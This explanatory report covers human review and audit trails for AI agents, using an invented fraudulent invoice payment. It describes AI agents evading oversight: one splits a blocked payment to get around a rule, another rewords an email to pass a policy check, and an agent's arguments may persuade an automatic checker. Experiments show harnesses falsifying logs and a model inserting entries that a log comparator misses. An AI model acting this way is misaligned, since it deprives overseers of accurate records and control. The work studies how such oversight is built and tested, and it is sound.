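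Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the checker had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results when it made the checker the default for many customers, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their employer's money. The decline over the session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had little at stake at the beginning too. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

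Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, a setting had approved the actions automatically. Some users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

An obvious error may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when they had just seen the agent's code fail its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The samples are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

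### Whether explanations improve accuracy

A preview could include the agent's explanation for the proposed action. If reviewers then approve more sound actions and fewer wrong ones, the explanation has improved their accuracy. If they approve more of both, it may only have made them more willing to approve. For example, reviewers might approve 80 of 100 sound payments and 50 of 100 wrong ones without an explanation, but 90 and 60 with one. They make 130 correct decisions either way, but ten more wrong payments go out with the explanation.

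Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research finding that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system unless the explanations make its output easier to check. They also cite a study in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but increased their false confidence. For fact-checking, He and colleagues cite similar findings, where people relied too much on convincing but wrong explanations from language models.

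Persuasive text may also mislead an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. When the company included both, the checker did worse at detecting actions that went too far. The test doesn't separate the effect of the prose from that of the tool results, but one of Anthropic's reasons for removing the prose was that an agent's arguments could lead the checker to a bad decision.

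The agent's sentence about INV-2291 would probably increase the reviewer's agreement with the agent more than the reviewer's accuracy, because it does not help the reviewer notice the missing call-back. A link to the call-back register search that returned no results would be more useful, because the reviewer could check it in seconds. If the company includes the agent's reason, it could place it below the evidence or show it only after the reviewer has made an initial decision.

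### A reviewer with 200 previews

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 payment previews, of which 2 are wrong. The reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones. This stops 1 wrong payment and about 6 valid payments, so roughly one rejection in seven is justified.

This reviewer approves 96.5% of the previews, almost the same share as users of Anthropic's coding agent approve. So a company can't tell from a high approval rate whether its reviewers catch half of all errors or none. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because somebody who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time, while the careful reviewer is right only 96.5%. A company needs to measure separately how many wrong actions its reviewers stop and how many sound ones they delay.

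Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much work it adds and how much harm it prevents. The median preview took 33 seconds with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. At that rate, 200 previews take 110 minutes. If the error is a payment of €48,200 to a fraudster and each unnecessary rejection leads to a phone call, the company should clearly keep the review. The review makes less sense for meeting-room bookings. If the reviewer instead caught only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, it would take about 735 previews on average to stop one error.

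A rule check could reduce the work by selecting 20 of the 200 previews for review. If both wrong payments are among the 20, the same reviewer still stops an average of 1 error, delays an average of about 0.5 valid payments and needs only 11 minutes. With fewer previews to read, the reviewer might also catch more errors. But if the rule check misses a wrong payment, nobody will review it before the money is sent.

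### Automation bias and Article 14

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for independent evidence. An employee who approves INV-2291 because the agent is usually right shows this bias, even if the preview makes the missing call-back clear. Unlike fatigue, it could affect someone who sees only one preview a day.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Zhao explains, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex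 I covers. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably falls outside both categories, but one that decides on consumer loans is probably covered.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, because a reviewer could describe the bias correctly and still approve almost every preview without reading it. A company can get better evidence by testing its reviewers with planted errors, much as Anthropic's study did. It could occasionally insert a preview of a payment that breaks PAY-4, make sure that the payment system cannot execute it, and record whether the reviewer rejects it. Reviewers would also see wrong payments more often, which might help them stay alert. If they miss most of the planted errors, the company should not count their approval as a safeguard, and the payment system should block any payment without a call-back unless someone with authority has issued a waiver.

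## What an audit trail should contain

The evidence links, rule results and approvals for INV-2291 help an auditor only if the company keeps them and can connect them to the payment. An audit trail is the set of records a company keeps so that an outsider can reconstruct and check what an agent did. Choosing fields based on the questions an auditor will ask is safer than storing only what the software already logs, which may leave out facts the company's own rules depend on.

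### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit must produce, which has five parts: what the agent did, in what context, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part corresponds to one of their five dimensions of auditability, and each dimension has two measures.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Does the evidence exist? | How good is it? |
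|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the needed fields in each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Number of steps, or length of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide | Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
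| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Level of protection, from 0 (none) to 3 (digital signatures) | Time needed to verify the whole record |

The measures for actions are:

coverage = (relevant actions with at least one recorded field) ÷ (all relevant actions)

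fidelity = average, over the covered actions, of (needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields)

Suppose a log has an entry for every payment, but each entry gives only the time and whether the payment tool returned an error. Coverage is 100%, but if an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a payment (payee, account, amount, time and result), fidelity is only 40%, and the auditor can't tell where the money went.

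The two measures for phases can also differ widely. A record that shows nine of ten phases scores 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this score cannot distinguish an unrecorded phase from one that never happened. Software may need to log the start and end of each phase to tell them apart.

A chain of responsibility runs from whatever carried out an action back to whoever asked for it. In one example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another developer's add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only B's call, an auditor can see that B made it, but not that A assigned the task or that the system chose the add-on during the run.

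A company cannot calculate coverage, the share of the agent's actions that were logged, from the log alone. A payment that the harness failed to log would be missing from both the count of logged actions and the total. For payments, the company can get the true total from the bank's list of debits.

Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds the company sets, but they don't suggest how high those should be. Averages are also a poor test for rare and expensive actions, since a log can cover 99% of relevant actions and still miss INV-2291. For payments above €25,000, the company should probably require 100% coverage.

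### A full record of the payment

The record below adds more invented details to the case: the rule check sent the payment to an employee, who approved it from the preview. The last column names the system that wrote each entry, so an auditor knows where a mistake could have come from.

| Part | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 12 May, 10:38:20. Employee E-031: "Pay the supplier invoices due today" | Chat interface |
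| Delegation | From E-031 to agent AP-2, for supplier invoices due on 12 May. From AP-2 to the payment tool | Authorization server |
| Versions | Exact release of the model, harness 7.1, prompt 41, payment tool 3.2, PAY-4 version 3 | Harness |
| Inputs seen | Prompt 41, which includes PAY-4. INV-2291. PO-8814, revision 1. GR-5520. The supplier's account number, without the date it changed. Copies of all of these | Harness |
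| Stated reason | "The invoice matches the purchase order and the goods were received." Author: the model. Time: 10:41:06, before the payment call | Harness, from the model's output |
| Proposed action | 10:41:07. Pay €48,200 to the account ending 7731 for INV-2291 | Harness |
| Rule result | 10:41:07. PAY-4, version 3. Order and receipt found. Bank details changed on 9 May. Search of the call-back register found no entry since then. Not met, sent to a reviewer | Rule check |
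| Approval | 10:41:52. Employee E-117 chose "Pay without call-back". Copy of the preview. Grant G-903, valid until 11:11:52. Waiver of the call-back: none | Authorization server |
| Executed action | 10:42:03. Paid €48,200 to the account ending 7731 for INV-2291 under grant G-903 | Payment system |
| Outcome | €48,200 debited on 12 May | Bank |

An auditor can conclude from this record that the payment broke PAY-4, because there was neither a call-back nor a waiver. E-117 approved it while the screen showed that the call-back was missing, and somebody had set up the payment system to accept an approval without a waiver. The record also shows that the agent had PAY-4 in its prompt and paid without looking up when the bank details had changed, but it does not show why the model produced the payment call.

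The proposed and executed actions need separate entries even though they match here. If the account numbers differed, the auditor would know that something had changed between the model's output and the payment.

An audit trail should record the agent's stated reason in its own field, along with who wrote it and when. If that field were called "reason for payment", readers could easily mistake the agent's statement for the company's justification. If an employee later asks why the agent paid, the answer should go into a new entry with its own date, and the original entry should stay unchanged.

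Version numbers are useful only if the company can still find what they refer to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an invented example of a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. When the complaint arrives months later, investigators need to know which model, prompt template and settings were live at the time of the recommendation, who approved them and whether anyone made an emergency change. They may have to search configuration files, software logs and emails to find out.

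Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose recording approvals and waivers as separate entries, with their reasons and scope. Their framework covers how a company selects, adapts and releases a model, but not the individual steps of an agent's run. It would complement the record above by showing who wrote prompt 41 and who approved its use.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that if a field needed to decide a rule is absent from every recorded step that could help decide it, the verdict is "undecidable", because deciding the rule requires every such field. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice because a field left out of the record's format is missing for every payment, and logging more of everything else doesn't help.

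Suppose the company's format had no field for the call-back search, and therefore no overall result for PAY-4. The table shows what an auditor could conclude about four payments. Each has a matching purchase order and, except where noted, a goods receipt.

| Payment | With the call-back field | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| INV-2291: €48,200, bank details changed 3 days earlier, no call-back | Violated | Undecidable |
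| €60,000, bank details changed 10 days earlier, call-back recorded | Complied | Undecidable |
| €31,000, same bank details for years | Complied | Complied |
| €30,000, bank details changed 5 days earlier, no goods receipt | Violated | Violated |

Without the field, an auditor cannot tell INV-2291 from a payment that an employee checked properly. The call-back requirement exists for these payments.

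The last two rows show that the proposition is slightly too strict. The call-back is one of the fields PAY-4 needs, so all four payments would be undecidable under the formal statement. But an auditor doesn't need that field if the bank details are old or the payment fails for another reason. The proposition is correct if *F* contains only the fields that matter to the payment being audited.

Another system may still hold the missing fact. For example, the auditor of INV-2291 could search the call-back register on 20 May. But if employees can add entries late or backdate them, that search won't show what the register contained on 12 May.

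Nian and colleagues also point out that later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace. To recover some information when logs are missing, they describe a technique that embeds a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text. An auditor with the right key can use the signal to work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the technique attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, attribution by agent was only about 22% to 24%, although other methods reached 4% at most. The technique may help assign responsibility, but it cannot reveal whether an employee made a telephone call.

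The safest approach is for the company to list the fields each rule needs and include them all in the record's format. Whoever changes a rule should also check the format. For example, if version 4 of PAY-4 required the employee to call the supplier's old number but the record didn't include the number dialled, an auditor couldn't tell from the record whether payments made under that version followed the rule.

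### Refusals, retries and actions that never happened

A log that records only actions contains nothing when an action doesn't happen. B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, proposes recording each authorization decision instead, because a decision exists whether or not an action follows it. Several kinds of event would otherwise disappear:

- **Refusals.** Suppose the rule check blocks the payment of INV-2291 and the agent then pays the supplier €24,100 twice. A log of completed payments shows two payments below the limit. With the refusal next to them, they look like a way around PAY-4.
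- **Retries.** In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was evading the policy.
- **Expired approvals.** Suppose E-117 approves a payment at 10:41, but the payment system is down until noon. The approval lasts only 30 minutes. If the record omits the expiry, a payment at noon appears to have permission.
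- **Actions not taken.** A supplier may ask in June why nobody has paid an invoice. The company needs to know whether the agent held the invoice for a missing call-back or never saw it.

B recommends making an entry at the start of a state that may never end, such as waiting for a call-back. If no other entry follows, a reader can infer that the invoice is still on hold. B concedes that the record doesn't show whether anyone is trying to reach the supplier.

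A recorded refusal doesn't show that a payment was stopped unless the payment system needs permission to pay. If the rule check is only advisory, the agent may have paid anyway. The time of the entry also matters, because software could write "refused" after the fact. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires software to record a refusal before the action would have run. For a payment by an AI system that counts as high-risk under EU law, it also requires two linked entries, one for the permission and one for the result. Sharif's March version didn't include either requirement.

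An expiry time that is too short makes normal work look like a series of violations in the audit trail. B mentions a measurement, reported on a mailing list, in which one such limit cut off about three quarters of long-running work. B recommends that the record include the rule that produced the limit, such as three times the task's expected duration, so that someone can judge whether the limit was reasonable.

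### Guidance and draft standards

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* is voluntary guidance from the Fintech Open Source Foundation, an industry group. It sets out four tiers of record-keeping:

| Tier | Intended for | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work that people review, or cases where a leak would be worse than a poor record | Basic security logs and a written explanation of why it keeps so little |
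| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Data sources, prompts, tool calls, times and outcomes |
| 2 | Significant business impact, decisions that affect customers | The same, plus reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk financial transactions, fully autonomous systems | All of these, plus full business context and protection against tampering |

INV-2291 belongs in Tier 3, but the order of the tiers is questionable for payments because a company that moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2 starts storing the agent's reasoning before it protects the log from alteration. For PAY-4, a protected entry for the call-back search is much more useful than several paragraphs of reasoning. FINOS notes that some providers hide part of their models' reasoning, which means that companies using those models cannot fully meet Tier 3. The hidden reasoning would not affect the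 verdict on INV-2291.

The proposals by B and Sharif are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft. It expires within six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF's standard notice allows people to cite it only as "work in progress". The IETF has not approved either draft, and no company has to follow them.

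Sharif specifies a format with 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and software version, the time, the kind of action and the outcome. The model's version and the governing policy are optional. To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of inputs and arguments instead of the raw data. An auditor can't read an amount from a hash, so they couldn't decide PAY-4 from these records alone. The company would need to keep the payment's details in a separate store, which the draft permits.

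B is more concerned with how much a record proves. Each record should disclose four things:

- whether its signature dates from the decision or from a later retrieval;
- what establishes that the decision came before the action;
- whether the system that wrote the record also enforces the decision;
- how anyone arrived at a deadline.

Matching entries from the authorization server and the payment system show that both systems agree on the €48,200 payment, but they don't prove that the approval came first. B's preferred proof is to make the payment depend on a single-use value that nobody could have known before the decision. Grant G-903 could work this way if the server put a new random number in each grant.

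*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft, covers agents that work across several organisations. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each participant would keep its own records, linked by a shared identifier, so the user could find out which agent was at fault.

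*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), the draft's first version, proposed four types of record, covering conversations with users, actions, delegations, and changes in permissions. The last type includes revocations and expiries, so an auditor could work out exactly what the agent was allowed to do at 10:42:03. For INV-2291, this design would supply most of what the record above contains, but someone would still have to specify the fields that PAY-4 needs.

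*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. B's draft still described the group as "proposed" in August. A company that needs an audit trail now must therefore design its own format, although it can borrow from all of these.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to FINOS, these logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and help the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor it under Article 26. FINOS concludes that a bank or insurer needs access to suitable records, and that it isn't enough for only the provider to have them.

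Article 19 requires providers to retain the automatic logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as for human oversight. Sharif's draft of 19 August 2026 still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

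These duties leave most of the record's format open, even for an agent they cover, such as one that decides on consumer loans. The Act lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the match, only for certain biometric identification systems. FINOS claims that its Tier 3 satisfies Article 12 and that Tiers 0 and 1 do not, but this is an industry group's reading, not a regulator's. A log could plausibly meet Article 12 and still not show whether the agent followed a company rule like PAY-4.

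Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Sharif claims that the proposed format supports both, but describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes, so a company should check the claim against the standards.

### Privacy, secrets and cost

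Storage is not the main obstacle to recording everything. Suppose an agent's run involves 14 calls to the model, each with 20,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters), for a total of roughly 1.1 megabytes of text. At 5,000 runs a day, the company would accumulate about 2 terabytes a year, which costs little to store compared with the loss of one large payment. Having the agent write extra reasoning costs more, as FINOS notes, because the company pays the model provider for every token.

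The greater drawback of a detailed log is that a thief or a curious employee could read it. A complete record may contain customers' names and bank details, confidential contracts and any passwords that passed through a tool call. It also shows what each employee asked for and approved. FINOS's Tier 0 exists because keeping a detailed log can be riskier than not having one. That might be true for an agent that helps programmers whose colleagues review all their code, but it's a poor reason to go without a detailed log for an agent that pays invoices.

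Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting sensitive text, encrypting it or keeping only hashes. They acknowledge that they haven't shown which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Redaction can easily remove a field needed to apply a rule. If the record keeps only the last four digits of an account number, for example, an auditor can't distinguish two accounts that both end in 7731.

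Hashes also don't protect data that someone could guess, so Sharif's draft goes too far in claiming that nobody can recover the original data from a hash. An outsider who knows everything about a payment except the amount can compute the hash for every amount up to €100,000 and see which one matches. A computer can check these 10 million possibilities in seconds. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this.

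A reasonable compromise is to keep two stores. The main record holds the fields needed to check the rules, in readable form. A second store holds full prompts and documents. Few people can open it, and the company deletes its contents sooner. The harness should remove passwords before it writes to either store, since no rule like PAY-4 depends on them.

How long to keep the main record depends on when someone might need it. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. Six months would be too short for INV-2291. If an auditor examines the company's annual accounts the following March, a record from 12 May will be ten months old. Tax and accounting laws often require companies to keep payment records for several years.

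People may also ask a company to erase their personal data. Under EU data protection law, the company can generally refuse if another law obliges it to keep the data. Otherwise, Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a marker that preserves its number, time and event type. The draft also sets the marker's outcome to "success", even if the original entry recorded a refusal. Preserving the original outcome would be better where it reveals nothing about the person.

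### How much existing agents record

Nian and colleagues cite the scan of six open-source projects mentioned earlier as evidence that agents fall short. Their tool reported 617 security findings and rated 44% of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

This is weak evidence about audit trails, because the scan counted security flaws and did not measure how completely the projects log their actions. A payment tool could accept unchecked input and still record every argument it received. The count may also be too high. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence group. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, an automatic review dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of the dismissed findings reflected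 deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the rate may not apply to the six projects. Some of the six are also research software, including a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, and nobody would expect these to keep records fit for an audit.

A survey of what deployed products record would be more informative. Nian and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 17 tools for monitoring agents, which states that it may have missed links between steps. Even a complete survey would show only what companies could record, since they may not have turned everything on. In Nian and colleagues' comparison of published methods, only their own framework covered all five dimensions. This is not surprising, because they designed the dimensions and assigned the ratings themselves.

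They also propose an "Auditability Card" on which a developer would answer six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens if logs are missing. The card for Aegis, their own example, discloses that the record doesn't fully show who delegated a task and that the system has no built-in way to recover lost logs. A company choosing an agent could ask the vendor to fill in the card, then request the full record of one test payment and check whether that record is enough to reach a verdict under PAY-4.

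## Whether the record can be trusted

An auditor can rely on the record of INV-2291 only if its entries are unaltered, complete and true. A record can have one of these properties without the others. If a bug made the rule check write "call-back found" on 12 May when the register had no entry, and nobody changed the log afterwards, that entry would be unaltered but false. If the agent also paid a second invoice that the harness never logged, the record would be incomplete even if every entry in it were unaltered and true. Financial auditors already make part of this distinction. Zhao notes that an international auditing standard separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books record every event).

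### Hash chains and signatures

The most common protection for a log is a hash chain, which uses the same kind of fingerprint that can tie an approval to a payment. For the entries about INV-2291, it would work like this:

1. The logging program computes a hash of the first entry, the employee's request at 10:38:20.
2. It combines that hash with the next entry and computes a hash of the two together.
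3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on all the entries before it: hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1)).
4. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

If somebody changes the account number in one entry, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. But a person who can edit the whole log can also recompute the later hashes, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes. The company can guard against this by regularly giving a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to somebody else, such as its auditor or a public timestamping service. If anyone then rewrites the earlier entries, the chain will no longer match the checkpoint.

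A digital signature adds evidence of who produced the log. The writer uses a secret key to compute a code from the log, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key computed it from exactly that log. Someone without the secret key therefore can't substitute a different log undetected. But if the harness holds the key, whoever controls the harness can rewrite the log and sign it again.

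Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only (the software adds entries but doesn't delete or reorder them), hash-chained and signed. They place Aegis, the program that intercepts tool calls, at the top level because it both chains and signs its records. They say this level lets an outsider verify a record "without relying on the original system". That is true for checking whether entries were changed later, but the outsider still relies on the system to record them accurately, so a signed log of false entries would also reach the top level.

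In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of Aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made Aider's harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This result was almost certain, because a hash covers whatever text the program receives, whether or not it is accurate. The demonstration is still useful to a company whose vendor offers a "tamper-proof" log as proof of what an agent did.

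### Missing entries in practice

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for coding. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework only partial credit. People rechecked a sample of the wider audit, but not this property. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

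One of the harnesses, SWE-agent, lost content from its records without interference from the researchers. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model, yet each record looked complete. In a payment log, the same behaviour could hide an agent's attempt to pay three accounts at once. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) would have misled a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

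Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial product, has also had missing log entries. It can find and summarise a company's files for an employee, and Microsoft documents that the audit log records these interactions automatically once a company turns on auditing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* is a first-hand account by the person who reported the gaps. On 4 July 2025, while testing a feature that relied on the log, he noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the file appearing in the log. He could also cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file it summarised. A dishonest employee could therefore have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual evidence.

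Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. According to Pistachio, it also told him it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, a year earlier. Companies that relied on the log during that year may be unable to tell which files Copilot opened.

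Pistachio describes the log as empty, and heise online's headline calls it falsified. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower fault, in which the log had an entry for the interaction but the entry lacked the file's name. The file's name is the field an auditor would most need. The article's author repeated the trick after the fix, and the log then listed the files.

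Pistachio explains that when Copilot reads a file for an employee, the audit log by design shows a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access. There was therefore apparently no separate entry from the file store to check Copilot's log against. A hash chain would not have helped either, since it would have protected an entry that was already incomplete.

Gaps in logging can return after they are fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers performed the administrative actions that Microsoft listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. Four kinds of entry were missing, including those for removing an agent's login requirement and for turning off its conversation log. Someone with editing rights could have made both changes, published the agent and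 then extracted its data anonymously. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but in later tests two of the four kinds of entry appeared only sometimes or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft told the researchers that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

Datadog sells monitoring software and Pistachio sells security training, so both have a commercial interest in such findings. Datadog's test is easy to copy, though. A company could have its agent make a small payment, attempt a forbidden one and let an approval expire, then check that the log contains each event. It should repeat the test after every update.

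### Whether a careful reader would notice

A careful enough reader might be able to tell from the record itself that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this with records from five coding harnesses on 14 programming tasks. Three language models read each record along with two items the harness had not written: the output of a failing test before the run and the final code changes. The models had to say what the agent did, what was wrong with the code and whether anyone had altered the record, and to quote their evidence. A program then determined who had written each quoted passage.

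For the question about alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy by removing something, rewording something or adding something that never happened. They kept improving the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could pick out the altered one no better than chance, so the results apply to careful forgeries. Volunteers did some of the same tasks.

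| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence with support beyond the agent's own words | The reader's own estimate of that share | Altered copies reported as altered | Unaltered records reported as altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 79% | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

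The models were good at finding the fault when they had the records. From the final code alone, they named it in at most 17% of runs, so the records were clearly useful. But all three models overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own statements, even though the measure was lenient and counted tool output copied into the harness's log as independent evidence.

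Gemini flagged the most alterations, but only because it tended to flag any record, altered or not. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at distinguishing altered records from sound ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Even its 5% false alarm rate would be a problem in an audit. If 10 of 1,000 payment records were altered, it would flag about 5 of them along with about 50 sound ones. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of the altered records and more than 400 sound ones.

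Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether Aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Both models did much better with the invented sentences, of which Claude flagged all 14 and DeepSeek 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log should therefore not assume that the summary will flag doubtful entries.

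### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second system, outside the harness, that keeps its own record of the same events. Any harness has to send messages to the model and act on other systems, so the researchers recorded both kinds of event in a ledger that the harness could not change. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, counting entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as additions or rewrites.

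In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before they ran the agents. The program detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It did report missing messages in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent had actually omitted them. Zero false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

In an earlier test, the program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms depended heavily on the rules for what to ignore. The comparison has to ignore text that the harness legitimately writes itself. With the exceptions chosen in advance, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. This fell to 1 after the researchers added exceptions, but they had already seen the records when they added them.

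In another test, a language model that had been given the rules tried to insert entries that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether that sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A revised version, which let each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. A payment check could have the same weakness. If it checked only whether a call-back to the supplier existed, one genuine call could appear to cover several changes of account.

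The harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers had it change any failing test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. A test failed in 11 of those runs. The ledger of messages contained the same false result as the log, but the ledger of processes showed that the test program had ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs. For INV-2291, the equivalent would be a harness that falsely reports to the model that a call-back exists. An auditor could discover this only from the call-back register, because every record of the conversation would contain the same false report.

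These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox where one team controlled all the agent's connections. That control is harder in a company whose agent works with a dozen outside services. The team's ledger also recorded only whether a program ended normally, not everything it printed. A second record of payments is in some ways easier to find, since the bank already keeps one. A debit on the bank statement with no entry in the agent's log is an omitted payment. A logged payment with no debit either failed or never happened.

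Two records can match and still be false. If the company's mail system and the harness held identical copies of the email of 9 May, the match would show what the email contained, but the account number in it could still belong to a fraudster.

### What makes a claim auditable

Companies make claims about their agents in general terms, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim must specify all of this before anyone looks at the records, and the auditor must be able to obtain those records.

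In Zhao's invented case, the general statement becomes "every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3". P-7 is the firm's rule that a signed-in person must first approve a grant for the exact recipient and attachment. Three systems keep the records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. An auditor can test the new claim, although it is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and emails sent in April.

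There are three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish one violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant email and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. Zhao takes the claim through five states of the evidence:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
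| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the grant came first | This email complied, but the others still need checking |
| For another, the chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
| For a third, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
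| The agent's signed log passes verification and shows three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the account |

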